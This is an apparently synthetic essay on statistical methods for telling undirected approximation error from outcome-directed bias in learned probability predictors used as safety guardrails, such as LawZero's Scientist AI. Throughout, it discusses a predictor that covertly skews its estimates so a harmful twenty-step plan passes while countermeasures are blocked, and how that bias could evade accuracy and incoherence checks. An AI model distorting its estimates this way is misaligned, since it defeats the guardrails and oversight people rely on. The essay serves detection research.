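# Telling random error from outcome-directed bias in learned probability estimates

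## Learned probability estimates and why the direction of their errors matters

Neural networks can learn to answer questions with probabilities. Given a statement and some background, a network returns a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the statement is true. The number is usually a little wrong because the network approximates a calculation that nobody could carry out exactly. This is mostly an ordinary engineering problem, and more training reduces the error. It becomes a safety problem when the errors, even small ones, keep pushing the people and programs that act on the answers toward one particular outcome. A single error is only the difference between two numbers, so nobody can tell from it alone which kind of problem produced it.

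A network that estimates probabilities is called a *predictor*, written Q, and Q(y|x) is the probability it gives in answer to the question y in the context x. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues are building a system of this kind at LawZero, whose *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a simple example. Given the claim that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, the predictor outputs 0.05. That number estimates the chance of rain, whereas a chatbot's probabilities are for which piece of text comes next.

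### The target, and why a network misses it

The error in a probability estimate is usually measured against another probability, the Bayesian posterior. A single outcome is a poor standard for a single estimate, because a 0.05 chance of rain is compatible with both rain and no rain. To compute the posterior, one starts with a *prior*, which gives each theory under consideration a weight before looking at the data. One then multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory assigned to the data, and rescales the results to sum to one. The *reference probability*, P(y|x), is the average of all the theories' answers to a question, using the new weights.

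Suppose two theories remain plausible given the data, with weights 0.7 and 0.3 (invented numbers). The first gives a laboratory procedure a 1% chance of injuring someone, and the second gives it a 40% chance. The posterior answer is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 13%. A network that had settled on the more likely theory would answer 1%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a safety reason for aiming at the posterior. Ordinary training objectives score a network just as well for putting all its weight on one of several equally good explanations as for spreading it across them, and the chosen explanation may be the one in which nobody gets hurt.

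The posterior can itself be wrong about the world if the data are thin or the prior is bad, so a predictor could match it perfectly and still mislead people. That problem is real, but the errors discussed here are the gaps between the predictor's estimates and the posterior used as its reference.

Learned estimates will differ from the exact average, which is out of reach because it requires a sum over everything the question leaves unstated. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, it is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but much harder to say how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet, since snow, sleet, the sprinkler or any combination of them could also be the cause. So developers use a lot of computation to train a network once, and the network can then approximate such sums quickly.

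That training can fail in at least two ways. The 2025 paper compares it to mapping a mountain range with only an altimeter, where height stands for the probability of a theory. The mapper may miss a whole mountain, meaning that training never samples some family of good theories, or may find the mountain but get the shape of its summit wrong, meaning that training misestimates the probabilities of the best theories in that family. The first failure gives no warning. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the design, which has a further source of sampling error. The system can refine an answer by averaging over a small set of explanations that a second network proposes, and a small set leaves out other explanations. All of these are forms of *approximation error*, which more computing power reduces even without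 new data.

Approximation error can be concentrated in rare situations. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) analyses a learned predictor whose average excess error in training, measured in bits, is at most η. In an environment to which the prior gives weight w, the part of the bound that comes from approximation grows like η/w, and Suwandi proves that no better bound is possible for some environments. When w is one in a thousand, this part is a thousand times η. The training objective places no constraint on predictions in situations that never occur in training. A good average score is therefore compatible with serious errors in rare situations, and many errors in one rare situation do not prove that anything directed them there.

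### Log-odds and deviation

Differences between raw probabilities are a poor measure of the gap between an answer and its reference. A five-point difference hardly matters for most purposes when the answer is 45% and the reference is 50%, but it may matter a great deal when the answer is 0.1% and the reference is 5.1%. *Log-odds* are a better measure because they stretch out the regions near 0 and 1, where the probabilities relevant to safety decisions tend to lie. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)), with natural logarithms throughout. They are zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it.

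The *deviation* d is the log-odds of the predictor's answer minus the log-odds of the reference. If the reference is 10% and the answer is 5%, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 19, the log-odds are −2.197 and −2.944, and d is −0.747. It is negative because the answer is too low. An answer of 45% against a reference of 50% is also five percentage points too low, but its d is only −0.201. Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, so Bengio and colleagues clip probabilities slightly short of both ends before converting them.

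### A guardrail and a plan of twenty steps

A *guardrail* is a component that blocks an action or an answer when the predicted probability of harm passes a threshold. In LawZero's toy case, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that figure, the system estimates a 30% probability that doing so would lead to harm. It compares this with the risk of saying nothing and returns "noprediction". The 2026 design makes this comparison in log-odds and withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set amount.

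This invented example uses a simpler guardrail, which blocks any action with a predicted probability of harm of 5% or more. A person or another AI system is attempting a harmful plan of twenty steps, each with a reference probability of 8%, and the plan fails if the guardrail blocks even one step. There are also many acceptable actions, each with a reference probability of 3%.

Suppose the predictor's estimate is off by exactly 0.75 in log-odds on every question, with a coin flip deciding the direction. An action with a true probability of 8% is then estimated at 3.9% or 15.5%, and one with a true probability of 3% at 1.4% or 6.1%. The guardrail passes half of the actions it should block and blocks half of those it should pass, so its users would soon complain. But the whole plan gets through only if all twenty flips come out low, which happens about once in a million attempts.

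If the errors on all twenty steps keep their size of 0.75 but are all negative, each step is estimated at 3.9%, and the plan goes through every time. Any measure of accuracy that depends only on the size of the errors gives these two predictors the same score.

A standard remedy for known inaccuracy is to leave a margin. Bengio and colleagues recommended in 2025 that a guardrail use a more conservative threshold wherever its estimates are uncertain. Moving the threshold down by 0.75 in log-odds, from 5% to 2.4%, would stop all twenty steps in the example. But the guardrail would then also block actions with a reference of 2% about half the time, where before it passed them all. The margin also protects only against errors no bigger than its designers allowed for. The accuracy guarantee in the 2026 paper covers queries as they typically arise in use, and Bengio and colleagues say that a predictor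 with finite training may still be overconfident on rare ones. Twenty questions among many millions are rare, so a predictor could be far off on exactly those twenty without noticeably changing its overall accuracy.

The coin-flip comparison assumes that errors are independent, but real errors in one network share causes. If training missed the family of theories under which this sort of plan is dangerous, all twenty estimates would be too low, even if nothing in the system aimed at an outcome. The same would happen with a predictor that underestimates all rare events. Such errors are *structured but undirected*, meaning that they follow a pattern unrelated to what the answers bring about. A harmful plan that passes a guardrail is therefore good evidence of correlated error, but much weaker evidence that the errors are directed toward an outcome.

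### Scientist AI and the errors its safety case is about

The direction of a predictor's errors matters most for Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as an alternative to AI agents, because it is meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing anything in it. Its training data distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that the network learns about people's goals as facts to be explained rather than imitating them. Training may reward a match with the posterior but must not reward an answer's effects on the world. Any agency the system needs is in ordinary, inspectable code around the predictor, and the predictor also serves as that code's guardrail. The 2026 paper calls such a predictor *disinterested*, meaning that it does not favor any of the outcomes its predictions could bring about.

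In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a goal-directed system, one with a stake in what happens, as breaking a symmetry because it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. On their account, even a simple classifier has a preference if its builders artificially give one class double weight. They add that a persistent goal in a complicated world requires many coordinated choices, each fitted to its circumstances, which a randomly initialised network is unlikely to make by chance.

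In 2025, Bengio and colleagues worried about questions with several equally valid answers, which arise when a question assumes something of probability zero. A hidden agent inside the network could then pick whichever answer pushed events in the direction it wanted, without being penalized in training. Their remedy was to ensure that every question has exactly one right answer. But a network with finite computing power only approximates that answer, which still leaves room for such a choice. The range of possible estimates is wide enough to matter if, as in the guardrail example, 3.9% and 8% lead to opposite decisions.

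The 2026 safety case covers harm that requires the guardrail to give either many false reassurances or a few enormous ones. One example is a mental-health chatbot that gradually does severe damage to users who were well when they started. If 100 users each had a conversation with 100 safety-critical turns, the guardrail would have to approve 10,000 dangerous replies. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with such a pattern of errors, though their argument rests on assumptions. The case explicitly excludes deliberate misuse by people and "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" that come from too little data or computation. Those mistakes may still be harmful, but margins and abstention are supposed to deal with them.

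The paper also suggests how to recognise the pattern. Intention is hard to be sure of, but "it has a statistically recognizable behavioral signature": a system reliably brings about an outcome that aimless behaviour would almost never reach. This idea is useful, but applying it requires an estimate of how often aimless errors would lead to that outcome, and the shared causes described above can make this much more frequent than if the errors were independent. Waiting to observe the outcome is also unsafe when it would be a catastrophe. Deviations in the probability estimates can be measured earlier, one per question, without anyone carrying out the plan. The paper does not provide a procedure for doing this. It defines a formal symmetry that an honest predictor should have, but offers it as a specification rather than "a practical black-box test".

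### Two hypotheses

Informally, a predictor's errors can be either undirected or directed toward an outcome. Undirected errors may be large, cluster, or run low on every rare event, but once you account for those patterns, knowing which outcome an estimate would help bring about doesn't help you predict whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the errors are directed, that knowledge does help, because estimates run too high where a high estimate promotes the outcome and too low where a low one does.

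The plain average of the deviations can't show whether the errors favour a particular outcome. Suppose the operators could stop the twenty-step plan with any of twenty actions, such as revoking a password or shutting down a server. A predictor biased toward the plan would underestimate the harm of the plan's steps and overestimate the harm of these countermeasures, so the guardrail would allow the steps and block the countermeasures. If it does both by 0.75, its average deviation is zero, even though all forty errors favour the plan. A predictor that merely underestimates rare harms has a strongly negative average deviation, but it also underestimates the harm of the countermeasures, which makes the plan easier to stop.

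A test therefore needs a record, for every question, of which direction of error would help the suspected outcome. If no outcome has been named, it needs a way to search for one. Its reference answers must have smaller errors than the bias it is looking for, and its statistic must distinguish bias toward the outcome from ordinary patterns such as underestimating rare events. Experiments that change how an answer will be used, without changing the evidence about the question, help a good deal. The test also needs enough questions to detect small errors, because these can be enough to move an estimate below a threshold. The errors in the example were 0.75 in log-odds, but an error of just over 0.50 puts a step with a reference of 8% below a 5% threshold, and a step that starts at 5.5% needs an error of only about 0.10.

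## What it means for an error to be directed at an outcome

A trained network is a fixed function, so it returns the same number whenever it is given the same question in the same context. Its error on any single question is therefore not random, and anyone who wants to test that error statistically has to specify what varies.

The random variation in a predictor's measured errors comes mostly from the choice of test questions. A tester draws perhaps a few hundred from the enormous number that the predictor could face, and another draw would give different deviations. Training also adds variation, because the starting weights and the selection of training examples at each step are partly random. Another run would produce a network with different errors, so Bengio and colleagues treat training as a probability distribution over networks. When their system averages over sampled explanations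 (Monte Carlo averaging), it also gives a slightly different answer to the same question each time.

A tester can reduce the sampling noise by asking a question many times and averaging the answers, but this only measures the deviation on that one question more precisely. Retraining with new random seeds shows what the training procedure tends to produce. Suppose that of ten runs, five produce networks biased toward some outcome and five produce networks biased against it just as strongly. The procedure has no tendency either way, but whichever network its developers deploy will be biased. Because people will rely on a single network, "noise" in the model below means variation from question to question within one network.

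### A model of the deviation

Write L for the log-odds of the reference probability. A simple model of the deviation d is then

d = a + b·L + β·s + noise

The coefficient a moves every answer up or down by the same amount, and b makes the deviation depend on how probable the event is. The *direction variable* s is +1 if a higher answer makes the target outcome more likely, −1 if it makes the outcome less likely, and 0 if the answer has no effect on the outcome. The *directed bias coefficient* β is the average deviation per unit of s after accounting for the other terms. The noise averages zero and is unrelated to L and s.

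If a, b and β are all zero, the error is unstructured. If β is zero but a or b is not, the error is structured but undirected. If β is nonzero, the error is an outcome-directed distortion, whatever the values of a and b. The distortion makes the target outcome more likely if β is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In the twenty-step example, the target outcome is the success of the harmful plan, so s is −1 for questions about the plan's steps and +1 for questions about the operators' countermeasures. The table shows the noise-free answers of four invented predictors.

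| Predictor | Step of the plan, reference 8% | Countermeasure, reference 8% | Unrelated question, reference 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers every answer (a = −0.75) | 3.9% | 3.9% | 81% |
| Exaggerates (b = 0.307) | 3.9% | 3.9% | 95% |
| Shrinks toward 0.1% (a = −1.160, b = −0.168) | 3.9% | 3.9% | 66% |
| Favours the plan (β = 0.75) | 3.9% | 15.5% | 90% |

The exaggerating predictor underestimates the probability of rare events and overestimates that of common ones. The shrinking predictor pulls every estimate toward 0.1%, as a network might if its training data included few dangerous procedures and it defaulted to the typical rate of harm. Neither error is related to the plan, but all four predictors give the same answer on the plan's steps.

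### How underestimating rare events imitates a goal

The main difficulty in testing for directed bias is that an undirected error can have the same effect. Guardrails use estimates of the probability of harm, harm is usually rare, and a low estimate usually means "permit". A predictor that underestimates every rare event will therefore let a harmful plan through even if it has no goal.

If a tester asks only about steps of the plan, s is −1 every time and the references are all 8%, so an average deviation of −0.75 could come from a, b or β. Asking about a thousand more steps would measure the deviation more precisely but would not identify its cause.

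The test needs questions with s = +1, but it also matters which ones are chosen. Suppose the tester adds twenty questions of the form "Is the security team already dealing with this?", each with a reference of 92%. A higher answer makes the operators stand down, which helps the plan, so s is +1. The exaggerating predictor deviates by +0.75 on these questions. All forty of its errors now favour the plan, even though β is still zero.

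If a tester leaves L out of the model and estimates the bias as half the difference between the two groups' average deviations, the result is β + b·δ, apart from noise. Here δ is half the difference between the groups' average log-odds. In the example, δ is 2.442, so b·δ is 0.307 × 2.442 = 0.75. All of the apparent bias comes from comparing rare events with common ones. The countermeasures in the table avoid this problem because they have the same reference as the steps and the opposite s.

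Matching on the reference probability controls for errors that depend only on that probability, but real networks will also make errors that depend on other things. A network that missed a family of theories in toxicology might underestimate harm in that subject alone. If most of the plan's steps involve toxicology and the countermeasures involve computers, the errors in the two groups will then differ even where the reference probabilities are equal. The tester can add terms for the subject and other factors, but the estimate of β can still be wrong if an important factor is left out. A more reliable approach is to change what people will do with an answer while keeping the question and the evidence the same, so that only s changes.

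### Repeatable errors

Research on AI failures often divides errors differently, by whether they recur. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They put the same question to the same language model at least 30 times, usually varying the random seed and, on multiple-choice benchmarks, also the worked examples in the prompt. They then split the error into two parts,

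error = bias² + variance

where bias is the distance from the correct answer to the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its average answer is right and all its error is scatter.

The models included Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and the tasks covered science and general-knowledge questions, coding, and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning tends to be longer on harder questions, so they also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about equally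 accurate.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They concluded that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

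However, a repeatable error need not favour any outcome. In the guardrail example, one predictor's errors were always 0.75 in size, with the sign set by a coin flip. Suppose the coin was flipped only once per question, during training, and the result was fixed in the weights. Every error now recurs exactly, so the variance is zero and so is the error-incoherence. The predictor that favours the plan at every step also scores zero. Error-incoherence can't distinguish the two because they differ in the sign of their bias, which squaring removes.

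RobertM raises a related objection in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointing out that a broken model giving the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent by this definition. A commenter on the post, apparently a member of the paper's team, agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues instead that the experiments on reasoning length do not establish the paper's conclusion.

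The measure can also miss directed bias. Suppose β is 0.1 and repeated answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 1, both in log-odds. If error is measured in squared log-odds, variance makes up 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%, of the total. The predictor then scores as almost completely incoherent, even though its average answer to every relevant question leans toward the outcome. RobertM gives a similar case with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Errors that small may not matter in practice, but the ratio of variance to error would not show whether they do.

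Another difference is that Hägele and colleagues measure bias from the correct answer, whereas d measures deviation from the posterior. A prediction of 87% that matches the posterior has a d of zero, but their definition counts it as partly biased if the statement turns out to be true. They also distinguish bias that occurs because a model departs from its training objective from bias that occurs because the objective departs from what its designers intended. A predictor's deviation from the posterior is the first kind, and a badly chosen prior is the second. Either can occur without any preference about outcomes.

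The result on averaging may be the most useful one for a test of β. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias did not change. A predictor that averages over sampled explanations should behave similarly, so averaging repeated samples would remove the scatter and leave the repeatable part of each deviation. The tester would still have to check whether that part varies with s.

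### Relabelling the future

Bengio and colleagues offer a definition of having no preferred outcome that does not depend on a list of error patterns. It starts from a *relabelling*, written σ, which rearranges complete possible histories of the world one for one. A relabelling must leave the past alone, including the training data, and must preserve the prior probability of every event. Reversing every future fair coin toss is a simple case. A predictor is *consequence-invariant* if

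Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every relabelling and every pair of questions that it can be asked. In the coin example, a question about heads becomes a question about tails, and the answer has to stay the same. Most relabellings are far more complicated, because one cannot simply exchange an event with its negation while the rest of the world stays consistent.

The exact posterior has this property. P(y|x) is the joint prior probability of x, y and the training data, divided by the joint prior probability of x and the data. A relabelling changes neither the data nor these two probabilities, so the ratio stays the same.

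The exaggerating and shrinking predictors both satisfy the property, because their answers depend only on the reference, which is the same before and after relabelling. So the error most easily mistaken for pursuit of a goal does not violate the property. A directed predictor violates it wherever a relabelling swaps the target outcome with another, equally probable outcome. The reference is the same for both versions of the question, but s changes sign, so the two answers can agree only if β·s = −β·s, which requires β to be zero.

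Unstructured errors also break the symmetry. A network with an accidental error of +0.2 on one question and −0.1 on its relabelled version does so without favouring any outcome. Bengio and colleagues point out that an untrained network will almost certainly break the symmetry, while a useless constant predictor satisfies it. They therefore require the symmetry of the training process rather than of each network it produces. Relabelling the network before and after an update must not change the probability of that update.

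They argue that this requirement excludes training objectives that reward outcomes. Suppose an objective scores one of two equally accurate predictors higher only because deploying it makes a preferred event more likely than an equally probable alternative. If the two events are exchanged, the objective should then favor the other predictor. But a consequence-invariant objective gives each predictor the same score before and after the exchange, so its ranking cannot reverse. An objective that rewards outcomes in this way is therefore not consequence-invariant.

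### The random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a marker on a line of whole numbers. At each step the marker moves one place left or right from its position z. Its probability of moving right is set to the predictor's estimate of that probability, kept between 1/4 and 3/4. Any estimate in that range is therefore correct, so accuracy alone does not determine which estimate the predictor should give.

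The relabelling here is a mirror. It flips all the future random bits and replaces each announced probability q with 1 − q, so that right and left change places and position z becomes −z. Consequence-invariance then gives

Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

Let f(z) = Q(right | z) − 1/2 be the push to the right at position z. Subtracting 1/2 from both sides of the equation gives f(z) = −f(−z), so f is an odd function. Setting z = 0 gives f(0) = −f(0), so f is zero at the centre.

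Suppose a predictor steers the marker toward +5 from any position. It has to push right at every position below 5, including 3 and −3. But if f(3) is 0.2, the symmetry requires f(−3) to be −0.2, which is a push to the left, away from the target. A consequence-invariant predictor therefore can't steer this way. It could push toward +5 on the right half of the line and toward −5 on the left half, but then a marker starting from zero would be equally likely to end up near either.

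A predictor can, however, hold the marker at zero and still be an odd function. It pushes left at 3 and right at −3, for example with f(3) = −0.2 and f(−3) = 0.2. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry gives no protection against steering toward a target that it leaves in place.

A variant of the example closes the gap by replacing the line with a ring of K positions and adding a random offset that makes every starting position equally probable. Relabellings can now rotate the ring, so a consequence-invariant predictor must push the marker equally hard at every position. The predictor might make the marker drift steadily around the ring, but it cannot make the marker settle anywhere. The variant also drops the assumption, required by the mirror, that all announced probabilities are equally likely under the prior. The rotation doesn't need it because it changes only random bits.

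In a realistic setting, the protection this gives depends on how many equally probable counterparts the target outcome has and whether the predictor's language can describe them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and leave it unanalysed. The symmetry places no constraint on a future event that the past already determines, because no relabelling moves it. Demonstrating a violation requires producing a relabelling that moves the events in question, which is why Bengio and colleagues offer the property only as a specification. This takes one line for a random walk, but for whether a laboratory procedure will injure someone, it would mean finding an exact symmetry in a model of the whole world. Estimating β is less ambitious and requires only a reference answer and the sign of s.

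### Two definitions of having a goal

Other researchers have tried to define the presence of a goal instead of its absence. Two of the definitions build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behaviour. Both require that assuming a goal predicts behaviour better than some alternative, but they use different alternatives.

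Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A *device* follows rules from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* chooses actions that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Each explanation is a weighted average over many candidates, devices with different rules or agents with different goals. If D is the probability that the devices give to the observed behaviour and G the probability that the agents give to it, and the two explanations start out equally likely, then Bayes' rule gives

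probability of an agent = G / (D + G)

One test compared agent and device explanations for a triangle moving through a grid with walls and coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. When it turned at every wall, the calculation strongly favoured a device. The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts that path better than the goal of reaching any of the balloons, though one could also describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

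A predictor that underestimates rare events is like the wall-follower. On questions about both steps and countermeasures, its short rule explains its errors better than the hypothesis that it favours the plan. But this result depends on which rules the observer included. Orseau and colleagues assume that either the agent explanation or the device explanation must account for everything, so a system can be classified as an agent simply because the right device is missing. Their method gave a 92% probability that a triangle moving at random was a device, even though neither explanation predicted its movement well.

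Including every possible rule has the opposite drawback. If the devices comprise all computer programs, weighted by length, then some of them simulate agents. As Orseau and colleagues note, describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed amount of extra code, which limits how much evidence for agency any behaviour can provide. A tester who keeps adding terms to the model of d has the same problem, because enough terms will reproduce s and leave nothing for β to explain.

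MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better the goal predicts its choices than a uniformly random guess does. For each level of success at the goal, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, then take whichever of these behaviours best predicts the system's choices. The score is the average log-probability this behaviour gives to those choices, minus the average for a uniformly random guess. A mouse that chooses between two directions and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The score is zero if the choices cannot affect success at the goal.

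Without rival rules, this measure is more likely to give a misleadingly high score to a predictor that underestimates rare events. If such a predictor leads the guardrail to permit all twenty steps, and the goal is for the plan to succeed, the score reaches its maximum of 20 × 0.69, or about 13.9. Adding the twenty countermeasures corrects this, because the guardrail permits those too and the plan fails. The score then drops to a small fraction of its maximum, since nearly any mixture of permissions and refusals would also have made the plan fail.

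MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment where an agent crossed a small grid beside a cliff. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score with respect to that goal fell. Many policies reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weak evidence of aiming at it. By the same reasoning, a predictor's bias towards an outcome that is likely anyway will be harder to detect from the outcome than from the predictor's individual deviations.

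MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system influences a distant outcome only through some intermediate events, it is at least as goal-directed toward those events as toward the outcome. So if the predictor can affect the plan only through the guardrail's decisions, a tester can study those decisions without waiting for the plan to succeed.

The question becomes trivial, though, if the target outcome is defined too close to the predictor's own output. Given a rich enough set of possible goals, every deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because one can always invent a goal of doing exactly what it did. The model of d has the same weakness. If s is +1 wherever a predictor's answer is too high and −1 wherever it is too low, β is positive for any predictor that makes errors. The target outcome has to be something in the world that the answers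 affect, and the tester has to work out s from those effects without looking at the errors.

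## Reference answers to measure errors against

Estimating β also usually requires a reference probability for each question. The exact posterior usually can't be computed, so the tester can use problems small enough to solve exactly, events whose outcomes are now known, a slower calculation by the same system, or estimates from other models or people. The tester can also do without a reference by comparing questions that must have the same answer. All five methods have errors or blind spots, and whether these vary with s matters more than how large they are.

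### How errors in the reference affect β

The estimated reference has an error e, in log-odds, so a tester who subtracts this estimate from the predictor's answer gets d − e instead of d. If half of n questions have s = +1, the other half have s = −1, and the two groups have the same average reference, the estimate of β is half the difference between the groups' average measured deviations.

If e is noise unrelated to s or to the predictor's own errors, it tends to average out, but it makes the estimate of β less precise. The standard error of β rises from σ/√n to √((σ² + τ²)/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in d and τ is that of e. With invented values of σ = 0.5 and τ = 1, the interval around β becomes 2.2 times as wide, and the tester needs five times as many questions to restore its original width.

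If the reference error e varies with s, adding more questions does not average it out and only narrows the interval around the wrong value. When e = γ·s plus noise, the measured coefficient is β − γ. Suppose the references come from safety experts who, out of caution, overestimate the harm of every step of the twenty-step plan by 0.3 and underestimate the harm of every countermeasure by 0.3. Then γ is −0.3, and a perfectly accurate predictor appears to favour the plan with a β of 0.3. If the reference instead has the same bias as the predictor, γ equals β and the measured bias is zero.

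Even independent noise can create a false bias, but only if the two groups' true references have different averages. The noise enters the model of d twice, because the tester subtracts the estimated reference to get the deviation and also uses it as L. A reference that is too high by chance produces a high L and a negative deviation, which looks like shrinkage. The fitted shrinkage then predicts lower deviations in the group with the higher references. The actual deviations aren't lower, so the difference ends up in β. In the earlier comparison of steps at around 8% with security questions at around 92%, a flawless predictor would get a β of about 0.49 if the true log-odds within each group had a standard deviation of 1 and τ were 0.5. If the tester has two independent estimates of each reference, using one for L and the other for the deviation removes the false bias in this example.

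### Problems with a computable posterior

The cleanest reference is an exact posterior. A tester can fully specify a small artificial world, including its prior and the probability of every observation, and calculate the right answer to any question about it. This reference has no noise, or only a little if the tester computes it with a long simulation.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared language models' probability estimates with calculated posteriors. They generated five fictional worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave the models the full probability rules and the results of the experiments so far, then asked how likely each class was. A formula gives the posterior in the simple version of these worlds, but the hard version requires a Monte Carlo simulation. Without step-by-step reasoning, none of the five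 models they tried was accurate even in the simple worlds. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answer however many experiments they had seen.

In the hard worlds, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation. It could not run one, so its answers were far off, and it sometimes reported invented simulation results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, its error fell almost to zero.

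They scored the answers by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Like the accuracy measures discussed so far, it doesn't show the direction of an error, so a tester looking for β would have to record the signed deviation on each question instead.

Large deviations from a known posterior can have ordinary causes. In an example from *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), a language model put almost all of its raw probability on one state of a financial market, while the calculated posterior favoured another. Two phrases in the prompt literally matched the model's choice, whereas the posterior combined five pieces of evidence with a prior. The same sensitivity to wording would look like a directed bias if the plan's steps happened to contain more reassuring phrases than the countermeasures.

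*Simulation-based calibration* checks a computed posterior without requiring the exact one. In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018), Talts, Betancourt and colleagues draw a true value from the prior, simulate data from it, and run the algorithm being tested on those data. They then draw, say, 99 samples from the algorithm's posterior and count how many fall below the true value. If the algorithm is exact, the true value and the samples come from the same distribution, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely.

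After many repetitions, the histogram of these counts should be flat. If the computed posteriors are too narrow, the counts pile up at both ends, and if they are too wide, the counts bunch in the middle. Samples that are too low raise the counts, so the histogram leans toward the high end. The method therefore reveals the direction of an error, at least for the quantity the tester chooses to rank. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) points out that this choice determines which errors the check can detect.

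A predictor that returns one probability gives no samples to rank, but the same reasoning provides a check on its averages. Exact posterior probabilities, averaged over data generated from the prior, equal the prior probability. If 8% of simulated worlds contain a harmful procedure, the predictor's answers should average 8% across all the simulated worlds. A predictor biased towards the plan would average less than 8% on the plan's steps and more than 8% on equally risky countermeasures.

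This check has a serious weakness, because a predictor that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes perfectly. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, note the same weakness in a related test, which measures how often a region that should contain the true value 95% of the time does contain it. They recommend adding a measure of how much the estimator has learned from the data. Averaging also hides errors that cancel across datasets. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, propose a version that checks the calculation for the observed data, which is closer to what someone relying on a particular answer needs to know.

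Using an approximate posterior as the reference is risky because it can be overconfident. Hermans and colleagues tested several methods of inferring a simulator's hidden settings from its output, on seven problems that ranged from a toy example to estimating the masses of colliding black holes. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, meaning that its regions contained the true value less often than they should. Running more simulations did not always fix this. Averaging five separately trained networks helped, though some averages were still overconfident.

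Hermans and colleagues prefer posteriors that are too wide to ones that are too narrow, because a scientist who rules out the truth is worse off than one who fails to rule out a falsehood. This preference doesn't help in estimating β. An overly cautious reference makes an exact predictor seem to exaggerate, while an overconfident reference makes the predictor seem to shrink its estimates toward 50%. Either kind of reference will produce a false β if the groups have different average references and the tester leaves L out of the model.

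The work can take a lot of computing time. Hermans and colleagues put the average for their common benchmarks at around 200 CPU days for methods that train one network to handle any dataset, and around 2,800 for methods that start again with each dataset. A trained predictor belongs to the first kind, since it can be run on thousands of simulated questions without retraining.

### Why the results may not transfer

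Results on solvable problems, such as classifying fictional proteins, matter only if a predictor that is unbiased on them is also unbiased on the questions a deployed guardrail faces, such as those about laboratories, passwords and servers. There are several reasons to doubt that it will be.

Problems that can be solved exactly differ in structure from those that can't. Talts and colleagues developed their method partly because exact answers exist only for the simplest models, which seldom resemble the ones people want to use. This difference can matter a lot. The two versions of the protein worlds differ only in whether the posterior has a formula, yet reasoning alone was enough for one and failed on the other. Suwandi's result on rare environments supports the same conclusion.

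On a real question, P(y|x) depends on everything in the predictor's training data. For a question about an artificial world, the calculated posterior is the correct reference only if the question specifies the whole world and the predictor accepts that specification and relies on nothing else. A predictor that also uses training data about real proteins will deviate from the calculated answer, possibly for good reasons.

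The main difficulty in using toy problems to test for directed bias is that their answers have no consequences. No answer about a fictional protein makes the target outcome more or less likely, so s is 0. The term β·s is then 0 whatever the value of β, so even a perfect score can't be used to estimate β. A tester can give the problem a realistic setting in which the answer seems to matter, but the predictor may recognise it as an exercise and answer differently than it would in a real case.

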